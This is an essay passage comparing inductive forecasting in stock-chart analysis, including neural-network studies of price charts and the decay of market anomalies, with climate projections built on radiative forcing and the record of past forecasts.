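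The best-known evidence for fundamental analysis comes from the investor Warren Buffett. In 1984 he listed nine funds that had beaten the market by wide margins, all run by people who bought shares for less than they thought the companies were worth. A few out of thousands of funds will always do well by luck, but Buffett said he had picked out most of these investors more than 15 years earlier. Picking them in advance would help rule out luck, but his readers had no list from that time to check, and couldn't tell whether he had also admired investors who later failed.

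### The regress objection

Curie's inference relied on a fact about crystals, but mineralogists had learned that fact by induction from earlier crystals. That induction needed a further fact to justify it, and so on. The philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn argue that the facts must become more and more general, until the theory relies on something like the uniformity of nature, which nobody can establish without assuming it. This is a version of David Hume's problem of induction.

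Norton replies that science has no such hierarchy. Its results support one another in a large tangle, and some chains of support lead back to where they started. He compares the doubter to a novice engineer who finds every beam in a structure well supported but still doubts that it will stand. Norton adds that if this reply fails, his theory does no worse than its competitors, which face the same problem.

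This is a fair defense of chemistry, but mutual support can't be enough on its own. Chartists' claims also support one another. They say that one average confirms the other, that trading volume confirms the trend, and that traders' psychology explains all of it. But physicists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, without using thermometer records. Such a measurement supports extending a trend much better than an explanation found by studying the trend.

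Norton suggests that the four approaches survive for social reasons, such as stubbornness and a steady supply of new traders. But unlike radium chloride, price patterns change when people learn about them. Norton reports this as an objection to technical analysis, whose critics say that any successful method would defeat itself. It also means that a pattern could be real in 1980 and gone by 2000, so there might never be enough evidence to settle on one approach.

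### Why prices might follow patterns

The simplest explanation for a usable pattern is that investors react slowly. Suppose news raises the value of a share from 100 to 110, but the price closes a fifth of the remaining gap each week. It rises to 102, then 103.6, then 104.9, and anyone who buys after the first week gains from the rest of the rise. Momentum among shares is consistent with this explanation.

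Investors' dislike of selling at a loss may be one reason for the delay. In 1998 the economist Terrance Odean reported on 10,000 accounts at a discount broker. On days when they sold something, investors sold 14.8 percent of their holdings that had gained value but only 9.8 percent of those that had lost value. Such investors slow a stock's rise after good news by selling too soon, and slow its fall after bad news by holding on. Edwards and Magee explain resistance levels similarly, saying that traders who bought just before a fall wait for the price to return to what they paid and then sell. Odean's result makes this plausible, but investors buy at many different prices, so their sales may not produce a level visible on a chart.

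Traders also follow one another. In 1990 Bradford De Long and three other economists showed that when the crowd pushes a price too high, well-informed traders can profit by buying first and selling later to people who chase the trend, rather than selling right away. Competition between traders can then strengthen a pattern for a while before removing it.

Carol Osler's work on currency orders describes the best-documented mechanism. A take-profit order is a customer's instruction to a dealer to close a position once the price has moved far enough in the customer's favor, and a stop-loss order is an instruction to close it once the price has moved too far against the customer. In 2003 Osler examined 9,655 of these orders from a large bank, worth more than $55 billion. Customers tended to place take-profit orders at round numbers and stop-loss orders just beyond them.

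Suppose the euro is rising toward $1.10. Customers with take-profit orders sell at $1.10, which slows the rise and may reverse it. If the price reaches $1.101 anyway, stop-loss orders force customers who had bet on a fall to buy, which pushes the price up further. This explains why chartists say that prices often turn at resistance but move quickly once they break through it. In 2005 Osler found that exchange rates moved unusually fast when they reached levels where stop-loss orders cluster. But the effects lasted hours rather than days, so they don't help someone who reads a weekly chart.

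### Charts read by a computer

Jiang, Kelly and Xiu's *(Re-)Imag(in)ing Price Trends* (2020, published in the Journal of Finance in 2023) is the strongest modern test of charting. They trained a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to recognize features in images, on pictures of price charts, without choosing any patterns in advance. Each picture showed daily prices, a moving average and trading volume. The network learned from charts of US shares from 1993–2000, then used later charts to estimate the chance that each share would rise.

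The test covered 2001–2019. Bocconi Students Investment Club's *Technical Analysis on Steroids* (2026) summarizes the results of buying the tenth of shares with the highest estimates and selling short the tenth with the lowest. This strategy's Sharpe ratios were 7.2, 6.8 and 4.9 for charts of 5, 20 and 60 days, compared with about 0.4 for the US stock market as a whole. Among the 500 largest companies, however, the ratio was only slightly above 1. According to Jiang and his colleagues, patterns learned from US shares predicted returns equally well in other countries, which is good evidence against data snooping.

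Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Price Charts Rhyme*, retrained the 20-day network and tested it on 2001–2025. They also tried a method closer to what a chartist does. For each share, they searched past charts of all shares for the 1,000 most similar to its latest chart, and averaged the returns over the five days that followed each one. They first measured similarity with a general image model that had not been trained on financial charts. They then retrained that model on charts from 1993–1999 so that it rated charts as similar if similar returns had followed.

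| Method | Return per year | Sharpe ratio | Sharpe ratio with more weight on large companies | Return after trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 61% | 4.46 | 1.82 | 29% |
| Matching, general image model | 26% | 2.81 | 0.87 | −6% |
| Matching, retrained model | 85% | 6.37 | 2.38 | 55% |

All three methods beat chance by a wide margin, so recent price charts contain information about the next week's returns. These results don't establish how much money a trader could make from that information.

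Chen and colleagues assumed a cost of 0.10 percent per trade for the largest companies and 0.20 percent for the rest. Those costs reduced the network's 61-point gain by 32 points, so costs a little under twice as high would have eliminated it. In their data, the average gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell is 0.6 percent. A trader who pays half the gap pays 0.3 percent on average, and at least 0.75 percent in the tenth of cases with the widest gaps. The predictions also work best for shares that are hard to trade. Before costs, the retrained model returned 14 percent a year in the fifth of shares that were easiest to trade and 119 percent in the hardest fifth. A large investor would probably have kept far less than the returns in the table.

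The shares that the retrained model ranked highest had fallen 2.7 percent amid heavy selling in the previous week, and gained 1.2 percent in the next. Chen and colleagues conclude that the selling had temporarily pushed prices too low. Some of the first week's rebound could come from prices bouncing between dealers' buying and selling quotes. But that bounce can't explain why the highest-ranked shares' lead over the lowest-ranked grew from 1.6 percent after one week to 2.6 percent after four.

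This supports the idea of reading charts more than it supports what chartists' manuals teach. The main effect is that recent moves partly reverse, whereas most chartists expect trends to continue. Textbook patterns appear in the retrained model, but on average they matter less to its predictions than the features that Chen and colleagues selected for their link to later returns. The two groups overlap, since some selected features, such as a late upward breakout, would be familiar to any chartist.

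The Bocconi students trained their own network for 20 large American companies. From 2021 to 2025 its Sharpe ratio was 0.42 before costs, compared with 0.78 for the S&P 500. The standard error was about 0.45, so this result proves little, though it is consistent with the weak results for large companies elsewhere.

### Why market patterns wear out

Traders who act on a pattern shrink it, but they stop when the remaining return no longer covers their costs and risks. If a pattern is worth 1 percent per trade and trading costs 0.3 percent, competition should reduce it to about 0.3 percent. Patterns should therefore last longest in shares that are expensive to trade, which is where Chen and colleagues found the largest returns.

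McLean and Pontiff's study of 97 published predictors supports this explanation. Profits fell by 58 percent after publication, and fell most for the predictors that had looked best in the original research. The remaining profits were larger in shares that are risky or costly to trade. After publication, each predictor's returns also began to move more closely with those of other published predictors, as one would expect if the same traders were now using all of them.

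The effect may not be universal. In 2020 Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller examined 241 such predictors in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Perhaps traders elsewhere face higher costs. Something else, such as cheaper trading, may also have reduced profits in America at about the time the research appeared.

A climate forecast can affect the climate only by changing what people do, mainly how much they emit, and the effect is slow. Every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and people emit about 40 billion tonnes a year, which adds about 0.18 °C per decade. If the world halved its emissions tomorrow, the temperature in ten years would be about 0.09 °C lower than otherwise, which is about the size of the random variation in a single year.

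### What physics adds to the temperature chart

Physicists can calculate the forcing from carbon dioxide without using the temperature record. A standard approximation, in watts per square meter, is

F = 5.35 ln(C/C₀)

where C₀ is the old concentration and C the new one. The concentration has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialization to about 425, which gives a forcing of 2.2. In 2015 Daniel Feldman and colleagues reported measuring the effect directly. At sites in Oklahoma and Alaska, the infrared radiation that carbon dioxide sends down to the ground had increased by 0.2 watts per square meter over a decade, in line with the theory.

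If the planet absorbs more energy than it emits, it has to warm until the two balance again. In 2021 Norman Loeb and colleagues reported that the imbalance had roughly doubled between 2005 and 2019, to about 1 watt per square meter, or 1.6 × 10²² joules a year over the whole Earth. They found a similar increase in satellite measurements of radiation and in measurements of ocean heat, which come mostly from thousands of floating robots. Satellites measure changes in the imbalance better than its exact size, so scientists use the ocean data to set the average level of the satellite record. The agreement about the increase is therefore more convincing than the agreement about the size.

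About 90 percent of the extra heat goes into the ocean. The surface record alone could not settle whether a slow natural swing might explain the warming, but ocean measurements help. If the ocean had warmed the air by releasing stored heat, the ocean would have cooled. Instead, both have warmed, and the ocean kept gaining heat during the supposed pause.

Ocean heat also varies much less from year to year, relative to its trend, than surface temperature does. Lijing Cheng and colleagues estimated in 2017 that detecting the trend by the same criterion takes about 4 years of data for ocean heat and 27 years for surface temperature.

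A natural change in clouds could in principle also let in more sunlight and warm both the air and the ocean. But different causes of warming produce different patterns of temperature change. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, the layer above it. A brighter sun would warm both. Measurements later showed that the stratosphere was cooling. Ozone loss explains much of the cooling in the lower stratosphere, so cooling in the upper stratosphere is better evidence of carbon dioxide's effect. In 2023 Benjamin Santer and colleagues found that including the upper stratosphere made the human influence stand out from natural variability about five times as clearly.

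Cooling of the upper atmosphere is useful evidence because extending the trend of rising surface temperatures gives no reason to expect any particular change 40 kilometers up.

### How earlier projections did

In 1972 John Sawyer of the Met Office predicted 0.6 °C of warming by the end of the century. The world had not warmed for about three decades, so extending the recent trend would not have produced this forecast. The temperature then rose by roughly half a degree.

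One accurate projection could be luck. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what had happened since. The projected rate of warming was consistent with observations in 10 of the 17.

A projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because the modelers guessed future emissions wrongly. To separate these errors, Hausfather and his colleagues compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing. Suppose a model assumed forcing would increase by 0.6 watts per square meter over a decade and projected 0.3 °C of warming. If forcing actually increased by 0.4 and the planet warmed by 0.2 °C, the projected warming was 50 percent too high, but the model's warming per unit of forcing was exactly right. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

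James Hansen's 1988 projection is a real case of this kind. Its middle scenario overestimated the warming by about 50 percent, mostly because the forcing grew more slowly than Hansen had assumed. One reason was that governments had agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals that are also powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty was itself a response to a scientific forecast about the ozone layer.

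Fourteen out of 17 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the projections were tested against the same planet over overlapping years. An accident that made one overly sensitive model look accurate could have done the same for others. Estimates of past forcing are also uncertain, which makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent. Some early projections were partly lucky. In 1975 Wallace Broecker correctly predicted rapid warming, but he combined the effect of carbon dioxide with natural cycles from a Greenland ice core, and those cycles turned out not to represent the whole planet.

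The projections have not become less accurate since. In 2007 the IPCC expected about 0.2 °C of warming per decade for the next two decades, and the recent estimate of 0.27 °C suggests that this was, if anything, too low. But in 2022 Hausfather and other climate scientists warned that some of the newest models respond too strongly to greenhouse gases, and that researchers should not simply average all the models together.

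### Should "no change" be the default?

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, think climate scientists have the burden of proof backwards. In their view, a forecaster facing a complex, poorly understood system should predict no change unless there is strong evidence for a better forecast. In 2007 they checked the IPCC's procedures against a list of forecasting principles. They found enough information to judge 89 of the principles and concluded that the IPCC had violated 72.

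They have reasons for this. In many fields, experts have been too sure of their forecasts, and complicated methods have often done no better than simple ones. Climate modelers also know past temperatures when they adjust their models, so a good fit to the past is weak evidence for a model.

But most of the evidence for their principles comes from business, economics and similar fields, where forecasters rarely know what is driving a series as well as physicists know the effect of carbon dioxide. "No change" is also a factual claim, because it assumes that nothing is pushing the temperature in one direction. Norton makes a similar point against the philosopher Alan Baker, who suggests trusting a general form of induction until there is a reason not to. Norton argues that a rule should be the default only if it is right most of the time.

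The accuracy of the no-change forecast depends on the true rate of warming. If the temperature rises at a steady rate b, a forecaster who predicts any rate between zero and 2b will eventually do better than one who predicts no change. In Green and Armstrong's test on data from 1851 to 1975, the actual trend was only a few hundredths of a degree per decade, so the rival forecast of 0.3 °C per decade was well outside this range. With warming of 0.2 °C per decade, the range extends to 0.4 °C per decade and includes the rival forecast.

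A 1990 forecast shows the difference. The IPCC's first report gave a best estimate of 0.3 °C of warming per decade if emissions kept growing as before, or about 1.1 °C by 2026. The underlying temperature has risen by a little over 0.8 °C. The IPCC's forecast was therefore about a quarter of a degree too high, while a forecast of no change would have been more than 0.8 °C too low.

Forecasts of warming and of no change are much closer in accuracy over ten years. In 2007 Armstrong challenged Al Gore to a $10,000 bet that temperatures would not change over the next decade, but Gore declined. If the rival forecast had been 0.3 °C of warming per decade and the true rate 0.2 °C, the rival forecast would have missed the underlying temperature by 0.1 °C at the end of the decade and Armstrong's by 0.2 °C, so a single El Niño could have decided the winner.

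### Two claims, four questions

The same questions apply to a strong claim from each field. The market claim is that the neural network's top-ranked tenth of US shares will do better next week than its bottom-ranked tenth. The climate claim is that 2036–2045 will be warmer on average than 2016–2025.

| Question | Market claim | Climate claim |
|---|---|---|
| What generates the series? | Trades by people with many motives; temporary selling pressure is a likely explanation for part of the pattern | Known forcings, plus natural fluctuations that mostly fade |
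| Was the period chosen afterwards? | The test years came after the training years, though researchers already knew that short-term reversals existed | The claim is about years that haven't happened yet, and the warming appears over any long period since the 1970s |
| How long is the record for the horizon? | 25 years of tests for a forecast of one week | About 50 years of steady warming for a forecast of 20 years |
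| Would acting on the forecast change it? | Yes, possibly within days | Only slowly, mainly through emissions |

The market claim has the longer record relative to how far ahead it forecasts. With a Sharpe ratio of 4.46 over 25 years, the average return is about 22 standard errors from zero, so luck isn't a serious explanation. The network's trades should make money in about 73 percent of weeks before trading costs and 62 percent after the costs that Chen and colleagues assumed. But those percentages hold only while few people trade on the forecast. If enough people do, the extra return will shrink until it no longer covers the cost of trading, and nobody can predict from the 25-year record when that will happen.

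For the climate claim, suppose that warming slows to 0.1 °C per decade, half the old rate and roughly what carbon dioxide alone would cause if the world halved its emissions immediately. The later decade would then be 0.2 °C warmer. With yearly noise of 0.1 °C and an autocorrelation of 0.6, the difference between two ten-year averages has a standard deviation of about 0.08 °C, so the claim would fail less than 1 percent of the time. Volcanic eruptions could also make the claim false, but one like Pinatubo's lowers a ten-year average by less than 0.1 °C, so it would take about three in the same decade.
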